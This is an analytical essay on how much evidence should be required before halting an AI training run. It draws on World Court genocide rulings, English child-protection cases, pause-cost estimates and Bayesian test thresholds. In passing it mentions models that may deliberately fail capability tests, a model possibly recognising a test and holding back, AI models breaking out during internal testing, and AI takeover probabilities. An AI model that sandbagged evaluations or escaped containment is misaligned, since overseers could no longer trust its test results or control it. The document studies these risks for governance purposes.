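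A court that cannot imprison anyone has no obvious reason to be this strict. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), a state's responsibility for genocide is not criminal, so the usual argument about punishing the innocent doesn't apply. Bills offers a better explanation, finding that the Court guards against lasting damage to a state's reputation, intrusion on its sovereignty, and harm to its relations with other states. The Court also has to protect itself, since it can hear a case only if the states involved have consented to its jurisdiction, and governments that feared a wrongful condemnation could stop consenting.

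Her comparison with other kinds of case supports this. When two states dispute a boundary, the Court often accepts whichever claim the evidence makes more plausible, or draws a line between the two, as it did for Romania and Ukraine in the Black Sea. A mistake in such a case harms one side about as much as the opposite mistake would harm the other, and neither side is accused of wrongdoing. In a case between Cameroon and Nigeria, the Court had to decide both a boundary and whether a state was responsible for wrongdoing, and it required a different level of proof for each.

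The case for a high standard is strong on these facts. A finding of genocide attaches to a whole country, including the many people who did nothing, and its enemies can cite it for generations. The Court's judgments are final, and a state can reopen one only in narrow circumstances, if new facts emerge. By 2007 the killings were almost twelve years in the past, so wrongly clearing Serbia would have denied Bosnia justice and weakened the deterrent for other governments, but it would not have let a massacre go ahead. In Kaplan's terms, L was below 1, so his formula gives a threshold above 50 per cent.

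Even for charges, though, I would not treat "fully conclusive" as a measured result of that calculation. Most of the harms Bills lists fall on the accused state or the Court. Weaker deterrence harms future victims, who are not parties to the case and have no say in whether the Court keeps its jurisdiction. Bills herself warns that a standard can be so demanding that it shields states from responsibility.

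The rule is also vague. Rosalyn Higgins, who presided over the Court in 2007, had already complained about this in a separate opinion (International Court of Justice, 2003). The case concerned Iranian oil platforms that the United States had destroyed, claiming self-defence, after a missile hit a tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. Judge Higgins wrote that there was general agreement that a graver charge requires more confidence in the evidence, but that the Court had told states little else about what would satisfy it. Her best example was the mine. Iranian mines with matching serial numbers had turned up in the same area, and the Court called the evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" without explaining what was missing. A halt rule that required "stronger evidence for graver risks" would also leave developers unsure what evidence was enough. It would point in the wrong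 direction too, demanding more proof as the danger grew, because Judge Higgins was describing charges, not risks.

### Acting on a serious risk

The Genocide Convention obliges states to prevent genocide as well as not to commit it. In the same 2007 judgment, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide begins as soon as a state learns, or should have learned, of "the existence of a serious risk". The Court reasoned that waiting until the killing starts would be absurd, since the purpose of the duty is to prevent it.

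This changed the outcome for Serbia. To prove complicity, Bosnia had to show that the authorities in Belgrade knew that genocide was about to happen or was under way. That claim failed because Bosnian Serb commanders decided to kill the men shortly before they did it, mostly between 13 and 16 July, and nobody had conclusively shown that Belgrade heard of the decision in time. To prove a breach of the duty to prevent, Bosnia needed to show only that Belgrade was aware of a serious danger, or should have been. The Court pointed to the hatred between the two communities, which Serbia's leaders knew about, and to a meeting on 14 July at which the European Union's negotiator pressed Slobodan Milošević, Serbia's president, for access to the people of Srebrenica. It also cited an American general's testimony that Milošević had later admitted to warning the Bosnian Serb commander "not to do this",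 although Milošević denied saying so. The Court found Serbia in breach because it had great influence over the killers and did nothing.

The Court still required a high level of certainty, but Bosnia had to prove that Belgrade could see a risk, rather than that it knew about a plan. A halt trigger can work the same way. A board may insist on strong proof that the test scores are genuine and the testers were competent, and still halt because those scores put the chance of danger at only 4 per cent.

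The Court said it was interpreting one convention, not laying down a general rule for every treaty with a duty to prevent something, so the precedent would not bind anyone who interprets a future AI agreement. It also did not say how probable a "serious" risk has to be. The duty requires a state to use the means reasonably available to it, within the limits of international law. Those means vary with the state's influence over the people involved. A serious risk therefore gives a government a reason to use its lawful powers over a developer at home, but does not permit it to bomb a data centre abroad.

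An AI rule should not copy the Convention's limit that makes a state liable for ignoring a serious risk only if genocide actually follows. Under such a rule, a developer that continued a run with a 20 per cent chance of danger would escape liability at least four times out of five. The decision is equally bad whether or not harm follows, so the breach should be the failure to halt.

The Court can also act on far less than proof by ordering provisional measures, which are emergency orders that protect the parties' rights until it decides the case. The state requesting them must show that the rights it claims are plausible and that there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm. Bosnia obtained such an order on 8 April 1993, nineteen days after it filed its case. The Court said it could not yet make definitive findings of fact, but it ordered Yugoslavia to take all measures within its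 power to prevent genocide. In 2007 it confirmed that the order had been binding and found that Serbia had disobeyed it.

The final judgment came almost fourteen years after Bosnia went to court. A training run lasts months, so a regulator who waited for that kind of proof would decide long after the run had finished. This is the best argument for treating a halt as a provisional measure, but the comparison makes a halt look somewhat easier to justify than it is. Under the 1993 order, Yugoslavia only had to do what the Genocide Convention already required, so an innocent government would have lost next to nothing by obeying, whereas a developer with a harmless model loses time and money when its run is halted.

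Provisional orders can also damage reputations. When South Africa accused Israel of genocide in Gaza, the Court issued its first order in January 2024 without deciding whether genocide had occurred. Bills notes that the press nevertheless reported it as a ruling on genocidal acts. A regulator can state in a halt order that it has made no finding, but it can't control how the press reports the order, so F may not be zero even for an order that accuses nobody.

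### A real possibility of harm

English child-protection law is a closer analogy to halting a run, because the judge has to predict harm and can still prevent it. Under the Children Act 1989, a court may place a child in local authority care only if the child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm.

The House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, considered what "likely" harm means in *In re H* (1996). A fifteen-year-old girl said that her mother's partner had sexually abused her for years. A jury acquitted him of rape, but the local authority still wanted to take her three younger sisters into care. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading speech, held that harm is likely if there is a real possibility of it, even if it isn't more likely than not. He defined a real possibility as one that a court cannot sensibly ignore given the nature and gravity of the feared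 harm. A one in twenty chance that a parent will kill a child could therefore justify an order, even though the same chance of an occasional slap would not.

Lord Nicholls also required that the possibility of harm rest on facts the local authority had proved on the balance of probabilities, and this condition decided the case. The only reason to fear for the younger girls was the eldest girl's allegation. The trial judge thought there was a real possibility that it was true, but he was not persuaded that it probably was. The House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that a suspicion of past abuse could not support a prediction of future abuse, and the girls stayed at home.

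Lord Browne-Wilkinson, one of the two dissenters, thought this was a poor way to assess risk. He imagined the people responsible for air-raid warnings in 1940 receiving five unconfirmed sightings of aircraft that might be enemy bombers. They could reasonably conclude that a raid was likely without being able to say that any particular sighting was correct. If each report independently had a 20 per cent chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be 67 per cent. The majority's rule would still exclude all five reports.

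Evidence about AI models is often like those sightings. A safety team may have five transcripts in which the model seems to have failed a task on purpose, each with a possible innocent explanation. Nobody can prove that any one of the failures was deliberate, but together they may be alarming. Lord Browne-Wilkinson's approach is plainly better for a decision about halting, as long as the team checks that the five are independent. If one fault in the testing software could explain them all, the chance is still about 20 per cent.

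The majority adopted its rule, however, because it did not want parents to lose their children when a social worker or a judge suspected them of something nobody could prove. The rule protects the person accused but misses some real dangers. A model has nothing comparable to lose, so most of that reason does not apply. The requirement that some facts be proved is still useful. A regulator should at least establish that the transcripts are authentic and come from the model in question. Otherwise it may be basing a guess about danger on a guess about what happened in the test.

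Lord Nicholls also said that the more serious an allegation is, the less likely it is to be true, and so the stronger the evidence must be. He insisted that this was a point about probability and did not raise the standard, but lower courts began to treat serious allegations as though they required a higher civil standard. The House of Lords ended this in *In re B* (2008), in which a judge had been unable to decide whether a man had abused his teenage stepdaughter. Baroness Hale held that facts must be found on the simple balance of probabilities, however serious the allegation or the consequences.

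She also rejected the assumption that serious wrongs are always improbable. Murder is rare, but it isn't improbable when somebody has found a body with its throat cut and no weapon nearby. Drug abuse by parents does serious harm and is common. In her best-known example, an animal in Regent's Park is more likely to be a dog than a lion, unless the witness saw it next to the lions' enclosure with the door open. The same reasoning applies to AI. People sometimes doubt any warning about a particular model because no model has yet caused a pandemic. But the danger is more likely if the model is much larger than a predecessor that only just missed the threshold.

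Baroness Hale's refusal to let consequences affect the standard conflicts with the error-cost formula. She argued that the consequences are serious either way, since a mistake can separate a child from a good family or leave a child with a dangerous one. This implies that L is about 1, which gives a standard of 50 per cent. That may be a fair average for disputes about what happened in a family. It also works for English courts because they consider the gravity of the feared harm later, when the judge asks whether there is a real possibility of it. A halt rule that fixed the standard at 50 per cent without this second stage would adopt the part of the English approach least suited to halting decisions.

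### Which AI findings are charges

These cases suggest sorting the findings of an AI regulator or treaty body by whether they are charges, meaning findings that somebody did wrong. If a finding could be true of a developer that had followed every rule, it is probably not a charge.

The claim "This state secretly trained a model during a moratorium" fails that check. It accuses a government of bad faith and could lead to sanctions or the collapse of the treaty, so F is very large if the claim is false. The World Court's approach is a reasonable guide, though the treaty should avoid the vagueness Judge Higgins complained about by stating the standard in advance. One candidate is "clear and convincing evidence", the standard Laudan proposed for serial felons. James Green, in *Fluctuating Evidentiary Standards for Self-Defence in the International Court of Justice*, infers from two self-defence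 cases that the Court was using this standard without saying so.

The finding "This model may be able to attack a power grid" passes the check. Careful developers can and do discover this kind of thing about their own models. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, whereas governments rarely volunteer that they have broken a treaty. The finding describes a hazard, much as a geologist might report that a dam could fail, and the harm that could result from missing the hazard should determine how much proof is required.

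A halt can still embarrass a company. Customers may leave, and investors may wonder what else is wrong. If a needless halt did $3 billion of damage to the developer's reputation in the running example, the threshold would rise from 4 per cent to about 9 per cent. That matters, but it is still far below the standard of proof for genocide. The stigma should also shrink if halts become routine.

The same run can lead to both kinds of finding. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is 10 per cent likely to be dangerous and also suspects that the company deleted the worst test results. If the threshold for a halt is 4 per cent, the regulator should halt the run now, but it should not fine the company or accuse it of fraud until it can prove the deletion to the higher standard. If the law requires a finding of misconduct before a halt, the run will continue while lawyers argue about the deletion.

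### Halting one state on suspicion

The sorting is hardest when a halt applies to a single state that denies having anything to stop. Suppose two rival states have agreed not to train models above a certain level. The first has satellite images of a data centre in the second that draws far more power than its declared use needs, and a defector says a large training run is under way there. Inspectors have not been inside. The first state asks an international body to order a halt.

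The body has to estimate how likely it is that the run exists and, if it does, that the model is dangerous. If it puts these probabilities at 50 and 40 per cent, the chance that a dangerous run is under way is 20 per cent. A halt order depends on that combined figure, but a finding that the second state broke the agreement depends only on whether the run exists, and 50 per cent is far too low for so serious a charge.

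The order needs more proof when it is directed at a state than at a company, even though a finding of breach has its own, higher threshold. An order directed at one state on the ground that it is hiding something is partly an accusation, whatever its wording. The state may also lose its lead over a rival that keeps training at the permitted level. If these harms add $10 billion to the cost of acting on a false suspicion, the threshold is 20 per cent, which is also the probability that the evidence supports. On these invented figures, the arguments for and against the order are evenly balanced. The right standard lies well above the 4 per cent that applies to a company's own model and well below what the World Court would require for a finding of guilt.

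The quality of the evidence is a problem too. In the Bosnia case, the International Court of Justice said it treats with caution material that comes from a single source or was prepared specially for the case. It gave no weight to prosecutors' indictments at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, because they were only one side's allegations. It preferred evidence from people with direct knowledge, especially statements against their own interest. A rival's intelligence file is the kind of evidence the court distrusts, and the rival may have its own reasons to want a halt. A defector who has worked in the building is a better source, though defectors also have motives.

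The body could weaken the accusation by changing the order. If the first state offered to halt a comparable run of its own at the same time, the direct cost would double to $4 billion, but the order would no longer single anybody out or give the accuser an advantage. If that removed the $10 billion of extra costs, the threshold would fall to 8 per cent, and the evidence would comfortably justify the halt. So a mutual halt can need less proof than a one-sided one, although it stops twice as much work. The offer is also some evidence that the suspicion is sincere, because a government that invented it to slow its rival down is less likely to pay for a halt of its own.

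Another option is to require the accused state to answer the evidence. *Consistency in the ICJ's Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022) describes a "prima facie" standard in the World Court's case law, under which one side's evidence counts as conclusive if the other side does not rebut it. An AI treaty could adopt this standard for halts. Once a state had produced evidence of a hidden run, the accused state would have to open the site or stop work there. This makes sense because only the accused state knows what its chips are doing.

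The Bosnia case shows what can happen without such a rule. Serbia supplied documents from its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out, citing military secrecy and national security. Bosnia asked the Court to shift the burden of proof to Serbia, at least on whether Serbia was responsible for the killers' acts. The Court pointed out that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence. It did not obtain the unedited documents, and said only that it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that it might draw its own conclusions. Similar treatment would benefit a state hiding a data centre.

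However, refusing inspection proves less than it seems to, because honest governments also have secrets. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors for years, and many people took this as a sign that it still had chemical and biological weapons. After the 2003 invasion, the United States and its allies found no stockpiles.

Matthew Waxman, a law professor at Columbia University, addressed that kind of uncertainty in *The Use of Force Against States That Might Have Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2009), which asks how sure a state must be that another has such weapons before it may attack. Broadly, he favoured an objective test of reasonableness over a fixed level of certainty, so that how much evidence is enough depends on the circumstances, including the suspected state's past behaviour. This flexibility helps because a government facing a hostile and secretive regime cannot always get proof, but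 it also makes the test easy to satisfy when the government that wants to attack is the one applying it.

Green's argument about self-defence is a useful counterweight. States decide for themselves whether they have suffered an armed attack, and a wrong or dishonest decision can kill many people. He concludes that the evidence rules for this question should be strict, explicit and the same in every case, though he accepts flexible standards elsewhere in international law. This fits the formula, because going to war by mistake does enormous harm. Suppose a war would cost $1 trillion and would avert $5 trillion of expected harm if a country's suspected weapons exist. The threshold for war is then a 20 per cent probability that they exist, even before counting the wrong done to a country that had none. If a $1 billion inspection would avert the same harm, its threshold would be 0.02 per cent.

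In the case of the hidden data centre, a 20 per cent suspicion can therefore justify a demand to inspect and, if the accused state refuses, a halt order that lasts until inspectors have been inside. It does not justify a missile strike, and the body should not treat the refusal as a finding of guilt. If the inspectors find nothing, the body should lift the order at once and announce that the suspicion was mistaken, because some of the damage to an innocent state lasts until it is publicly cleared.

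## Estimating the cost of a pause and the cost of a miss

Every halt threshold so far uses invented figures, usually a halt that costs $2 billion and averts $50 billion of expected harm. To set a real threshold, a developer or regulator has to estimate the components of K, the cost of the halt, and of A, the harm it would avert.

### What a pause costs

Idle computing capacity is the easiest cost to estimate. Leaving one reserved server with Nvidia H100 chips unused over a long weekend costs almost $4,000 (Rojas, 2026, *A single idle cloud server racks up almost $4,000*), because cloud companies charge for the reservation whether or not the server is used. Such a server usually holds eight chips, so a halted run on 100,000 chips would waste about $50 million every three days, or $500 million a month. At that rate, the $2 billion in the running example would cover a four-month halt.

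The real figure is probably lower. A developer that rents tens of thousands of chips pays less for each, and one that owns its chips mainly loses part of their useful life. If it bought $3 billion of equipment and expects to replace it after five years, an idle month wastes about $50 million. Companies already tolerate losses like this. Singh (2026), in *Explained*, describes a Business Insider report that Amazon expected about $5 billion of Nvidia server racks in August and about $3 billion a month after that, and was storing some of them in warehouses until its data centres had enough electricity.

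Halted chips can also do other work. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the non-profit research group AI Futures Project, proposes several ways to slow AI development. The simplest would make companies use all their computing power to serve customers with existing models, so they would still earn revenue. Companies could also rent out the chips, as some AI developers already do with spare capacity, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, though it would be harder to find renters for 100,000 chips at once.

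Delayed revenue may cost the developer more than the chips. If rivals would overtake its new model in a year, a four-month delay removes a third of the time it could sell the best model on the market. A regulator should count much less of this loss, because a customer who buys from a rival still gets a service and the rival gets the money. The public loses the difference between the delayed model and the next best one.

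That loss depends heavily on how far ahead one looks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models the period in which AI goes from automating all programming to outperforming the best human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The developer divides a growing stock of chips among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. In the most cautious plan, it spends a year on safety research alone, and customers get nothing until month 30. They lose all the value of the first two years but only 13 per cent of the five-year total, because later services are worth so much more. Another plan, which works only if safety research is more productive, reduces the loss to 4.1 per cent.

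A halted developer also loses ground to its rivals. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead partly because the rival learns from the leader. The AI Futures Project argues that a pause in the United States would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to train on and worse algorithms to steal.

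Finally, a pause can create dangers. If a careful developer stops and a careless one doesn't, the careless one may build the next dangerous model. A developer also keeps acquiring chips during a pause, so it can advance faster when it resumes, which leaves testers less time at each level of ability. Researchers call this a compute overhang.

Gan finds that a pause can raise or lower the risk. He separates the danger of keeping a model in use, which accumulates every month, from the danger of each step to a stronger model, which he assumes does not depend on how long the step takes. Even if safety research achieved nothing, a year's pause at the start of the 18 months would lower the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the developer would wait while its model was fairly harmless and then move quickly through the dangerous levels. A pause that began after about month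 13 would raise the probability, because the developer would be waiting with a dangerous model in use. If fast steps are riskier than slow ones, as people who worry about an overhang believe, the benefit of the early pause could disappear.

These dangers belong in K, since they arise whether or not the halted model is dangerous. Their expected cost can easily exceed the cost of the chips. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a halt that made it a tenth of a percentage point more likely would add $10 billion to K in expectation. In the running example, K would rise from $2 billion to $12 billion, and the threshold from 4 to 24 per cent.

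| Cost | Who bears it | If the pause lasts longer | If more developers stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle chips | The developer, its investors and its suppliers | Grows steadily until the chips find other work | Grows with each developer, and spare chips become harder to rent out |
| Delayed revenue | The developer and its investors | Grows faster once customers start to leave | Falls for each developer, because customers have no better alternative |
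| Delayed benefits | The public | Grows steadily | Small while others offer similar models, large if everyone stops |
| Lost lead | The developer and its home country | Grows steeply as the lead runs out | Shrinks, and disappears if every rival stops |
| A careless rival takes over | Everyone | Becomes likelier as the lead runs out | Shrinks |
| A faster jump afterwards | Everyone | Grows as new chips accumulate | Grows, because chips accumulate across the industry |

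A halt of a few weeks therefore does little harm beyond the expense of idle chips, but one that outlasts the developer's lead may put competitors ahead and make everyone else less safe.

### What a halt can prevent

The harm that a halt averts has three parts:

A = e × q × H

H is the harm done if the capability leads to a catastrophe. The probability that it does is q, which covers theft, misuse and the model acting on its own. The share of that expected harm that the halt would prevent is e. If H is $10 trillion, e is a half and a halt costs $2 billion, the threshold depends on q:

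| Probability that the capability leads to catastrophe (q) | Avertable harm (A) | Halt threshold (p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $50 billion | 4% |
| 0.1% | $5 billion | 40% |
| 0.01% | $0.5 billion | None, because the halt costs more than it averts |

The break-even point is q = 0.04 per cent. The catastrophe is equally bad in every row, so a safety team that shows its board only how bad the worst case would be gives it no reason to stop or to continue.

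Few people can tell by intuition whether q is nearer 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, so it helps to split it into steps. For example, if a group must complete six steps to make and use a biological weapon, with a 30 per cent chance of success at each, its chance of completing all six is 0.07 per cent. A model that raised the chance to 90 per cent on two of the steps would raise the overall chance to 0.66 per cent. Only the increase, about 0.58 points, is due to the model, which gives a threshold of about 7 per cent if one group makes one serious attempt. If the model did so for only one step, the threshold would be 27 per cent.

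The value of e depends mostly on what happens during the halt. If nobody builds better safeguards and the developer then resumes as before, the halt only postpones the harm. Suppose defenders need two years to make a capability harmless, and a rival trains an equally dangerous model six months after the halt begins. If the harm would be spread evenly over the two years, the halt prevents at most a quarter of it.

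This is a strong argument for binding several developers to halt together. If two rivals are close behind, one company's halt might prevent only 10 per cent of the harm, while a halt by all three might prevent 50 per cent. With q at 1 per cent, the single halt costs $2 billion and averts $10 billion, so its threshold is 20 per cent. The joint halt costs $6 billion and averts $50 billion, so its threshold is 12 per cent.

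A company that counted only its own losses would get a different answer from a regulator. It pays most of the $2 billion, but other people suffer most of the harm, and a company can't pay more compensation than it can raise. If it expected to bear 2 per cent of the $50 billion, its own A would be $1 billion, which is less than it would pay for the pause, so it would never halt.

### How others have priced the harm

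Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to put developers' differing capability thresholds on a common scale by estimating the harm a model at each level would do in a year. For each type of attack, they multiplied the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. They then subtracted the harm expected without AI and added up the results.

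For cyberattacks, they start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten types of attack and estimate how much harm a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add if anyone could use it through a public interface. In tests on a simulated corporate network, that model completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. For ransomware against large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI and a further 5,000 with it. If 60 per cent of the extra attempts succeed and each success does $4 million of damage, the added harm is $12 billion a year. The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion a year.

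Most of that is ordinary crime. Phishing, fraud, common malware and ransomware against small firms account for nearly $50 billion, while attacks on critical infrastructure add about $10 million. The headline figure would also be the wrong value of A for a decision about one new model, because the same method gives $49.9 billion a year even for a model that cannot complete the simulated attack at all. Only about $18 billion depends on the ability that Mythos Preview has and its predecessors lacked. With $18 billion as A, e at a half and a single year's harm, a $2 billion halt has a threshold of 22 per cent, compared with 6 per cent using the headline figure.

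The estimate also changes with who can use the model:

| Who has access | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, who can download and modify the model | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a public interface | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through an interface with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff only | Less than $0.01 billion |

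On these figures, restricting access would prevent nearly all the harm without stopping any training. But the calculation covers only misuse by people, so it leaves out cases like the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's models broke out during internal testing. A halt matters most for dangers that arise before release, which are counted as almost zero in the bottom row.

Anterola and colleagues admit that their numbers are weak and call them illustrative. They chose the ten rows to add up to $500 billion, so the large share assigned to ordinary crime is an assumption. They have no measurements to support the figures for restricted access. They also assume that AI gives defenders no help. If AI cancelled three-quarters of the harm from ordinary crime, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. When they estimate the chance of a successful attack on a large company's network one phase at a time,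 they get 8.4 per cent instead of 60 per cent.

They do not compare any of this with the cost of stopping a run. They propose stricter safeguards once a model can complete the simulated attack at all within a fixed computing budget, and they say this rule would stand even if the dollar figures changed. An auditor could easily check the rule, but it would not tell a developer whether the danger justifies a $2 billion halt.

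They decline to give a number for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks have been so rare in modern times that the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm are all guesses. Some of the best evidence comes from Anthropic's trials, which compare how well people plan with and without a model's help. Claude Opus 4 multiplied their scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so the differences may be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the test and held back. Biological weapons are among the dangers where H could be largest, but nobody can yet say with confidence which row of the table for q applies to them.

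For AI that automates AI research, they leave harm out and adapt OpenAI's threshold for the speed of progress, interpreting "several months" as at least three. They estimate that Mythos Preview reached 2.7 times the earlier rate of progress, below the required five times.

State laws use much simpler definitions. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. That threshold may be sensible for deciding which risks a company must manage and report, but it is too low to justify a long halt. A $2 billion halt would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to prevent a $1 billion disaster. With q at 1 per cent and e at a half, H must exceed $400 billion before such a halt can be worthwhile at any probability.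 OpenAI's definition of severe harm is in roughly the right range, but xAI's $1 billion threshold for misuse is too low.

### How costly is delay?

The most disputed part of K is what the public loses by waiting. Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that this loss is enormous. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might prevent most of those deaths by curing disease and ageing. He compares developing it to surgery for heart disease rather than to Russian roulette, since the patient must weigh the risk of surgery against the risk of going without it.

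In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is how long they would live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so x can be as high as 97 per cent.

That limit of about 97 per cent is less of a recommendation than it sounds. The calculation compares average years of life, so a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years counts as slightly better than 40 years for certain, though very few people would take that gamble. The limit also depends on the 1,400-year estimate, and would be 33 per cent if superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40. Finally, the calculation compares launching now with never launching, whereas a halt only postpones the launch.

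Bostrom's later models allow for waiting while safety research reduces the risk, and the best delay is then usually a few years at most. The longest delays are best when the risk falls at a moderate rate, because a long wait is unnecessary if it falls very quickly and does little good if it hardly falls at all. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after a highly capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it. So even someone who thinks delay does great harm has a reason to support a short halt that lets testers examine a model. Bostrom also points out that delay would hurt people who are old, ill or poor the most, because they have the most to gain from an early launch.

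The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), argues against acting on the risk by contrasting the certain benefits of AI with a danger about which there is no consensus. But a halt only delays those benefits, so K should include only what people lose from the delay. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* replies that the precautionary principle in international law calls for cost-effective measures, which is different from weighing costs against benefits. A cost-effectiveness test helps a regulator find the least costly way to reach a goal, but it cannot show that the goal is worth its cost.

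Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematical statistician, calls arguments like Bostrom's "abhorrent" in present circumstances. His objection doesn't depend on future generations, because he is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Many others do count people not yet born. Bostrom left them out on purpose, and in a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he stressed that an overall verdict would have to consider factors he had not covered. In 2003 he had argued that if future lives count, even very long delays can be justified in theory, as long as they make extinction less likely.

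Economists can reach a similar conclusion through risk aversion. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who, with a realistic degree of risk aversion, would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe. For such a planner, each increase in wealth matters much less than the one before, so no amount of growth can make up for a substantial chance of extinction. Bostrom also included risk aversion, but he used a much milder degree and applied it to years of life instead of wealth, which lengthened the delays he calculated only somewhat.

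People who take the risk this seriously propose very long pauses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for a global halt and warns that even five years might not be enough. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

The two sides are easier to compare if each states how much a halt must lower the risk to be worthwhile. If superintelligence would end nearly all deaths and a four-month halt would delay it by the full four months, about 20 million people would die during the delay, or 0.25 per cent of the world's population. Someone who counts only living people, and counts them equally, should accept the halt if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by more than 0.25 percentage points. With the death rate in Bostrom's model, one person in 40 each year,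 that threshold would be about 0.8 points. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a far smaller reduction, but neither should accept a halt that raises the risk.

For a halt of months, then, the disagreement depends less on whose lives count than on how much the halt reduces the risk. If it reduces the risk by a full percentage point, both sides should accept it. The AI Futures Project supposes, for illustration, that careful regulation could cut the chance of an AI takeover from 75 to about 40 per cent. Even over five years, that would average more than two points every four months. In Gan's most cautious plan the risk falls from 75 to 8 per cent, but if safety research achieves nothing, a badly timed pause raises the risk. The two sets of figures are not independent, because Gan based his scenario on the AI Futures Project's judgements. He also stresses that nobody has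 measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

The choice of whose lives to count matters much more when a moratorium lasts many years. On the same assumptions, a ten-year delay would result in the deaths of about 620 million people, or nearly 8 per cent of those now alive. Someone who counts only people alive today would want a very large reduction in risk in return, but a small reduction might still be enough for someone who counts every future generation.

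Halting a single run would usually delay superintelligence by less time than the halt lasts. Other developers would continue, and the halted developer could make up some of the time with chips that arrived during the halt. Halting one of the twenty ambiguous runs, with a 20 per cent chance of danger, a q of 1 per cent and an e of a half, lowers the chance of catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that reduction is too small to justify delaying superintelligence by four months. If only a tenth of that delay carried through, the reduction would be four times what is needed.

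## Turning the threshold into a demand on test results

A developer that has estimated K and A knows how probable the danger must be before it should halt. No test measures that probability directly. A test might show that a model solved nine hacking tasks out of thirty, or gave dangerous advice in three conversations out of a thousand. The safety team then has to work out how much such a result should change its initial estimate of the probability.

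### From a test result to a probability

The calculation is easiest in odds, which are the probability that the capability is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A probability of 1 per cent is odds of 1 to 99. The 4 per cent threshold in the running example is odds of 1 to 24. Bayes' rule updates the odds by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the result is if the capability is present than if it is absent:

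posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a test flags 80 per cent of the models that have a dangerous capability and 10 per cent of those that don't. A flag is eight times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, so its likelihood ratio is 8. If the prior probability of the capability is 1 per cent, a flag raises the odds from 1/99 to 8/99, a probability of about 7.5 per cent, and the developer should halt.

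To trigger a halt, a test result needs a likelihood ratio equal to the threshold odds divided by the prior odds. With a 1 per cent prior (odds of 1 to 99) and a 4 per cent threshold (odds of 1 to 24), the required ratio is 99/24, or about 4. If the threshold were the balance of probabilities, with odds of 1 to 1, the required ratio would be 99.

| Prior | Ratio needed at a 4% threshold | Ratio needed at 50% | Ratio needed at 95% |
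|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 42 | 999 | 18,981 |
| 1% | 4.1 | 99 | 1,881 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 19 | 361 |
| 20% | 0.17 | 4 | 76 |

Suppose a model has a 1 per cent prior probability of being dangerous, and a test flags 80 per cent of dangerous models. A positive result would raise that probability to 50 per cent, the balance of probabilities, only if the test wrongly flagged no more than about one in 124 harmless models. Few tests of AI models are likely to have so few false alarms, so a regulator who insists on 50 per cent will rarely halt a training run on the strength of one test.

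Legal scholars have paid only modest attention to likelihood ratios, mostly in connection with expert evidence such as DNA tests, and Kaplow points out that they are much more familiar in medicine. Newcomers tend to make mistakes that courts already know, several of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* discusses. A board told that a flag is eight times as likely from a dangerous model as from a harmless one may conclude that the model is probably dangerous. This ignores the prior probability of danger, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The defence attorney's fallacy is to dismiss the flag because more than nine in ten flagged models are harmless, even though the flag has raised the probability of danger more than sevenfold.

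The figure of 99 also depends on what the balance of probabilities means. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues that a court applying it compares the probabilities of rival accounts rather than asking whether one exceeds 50 per cent. The two methods agree if "dangerous" and "harmless" are the only accounts, but they can differ if there are several innocent explanations. A team might think it 40 per cent likely that the model has the skill, 35 per cent likely that the answers had leaked into its training data, and 25 per cent likely that the scoring software was faulty. Danger is then the most probable account despite being below 50 per cent, so a lower likelihood ratio would be enough. But like the 50 per cent rule, this comparison does not account for the harm a missed danger could cause.

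### When the developer has to show safety

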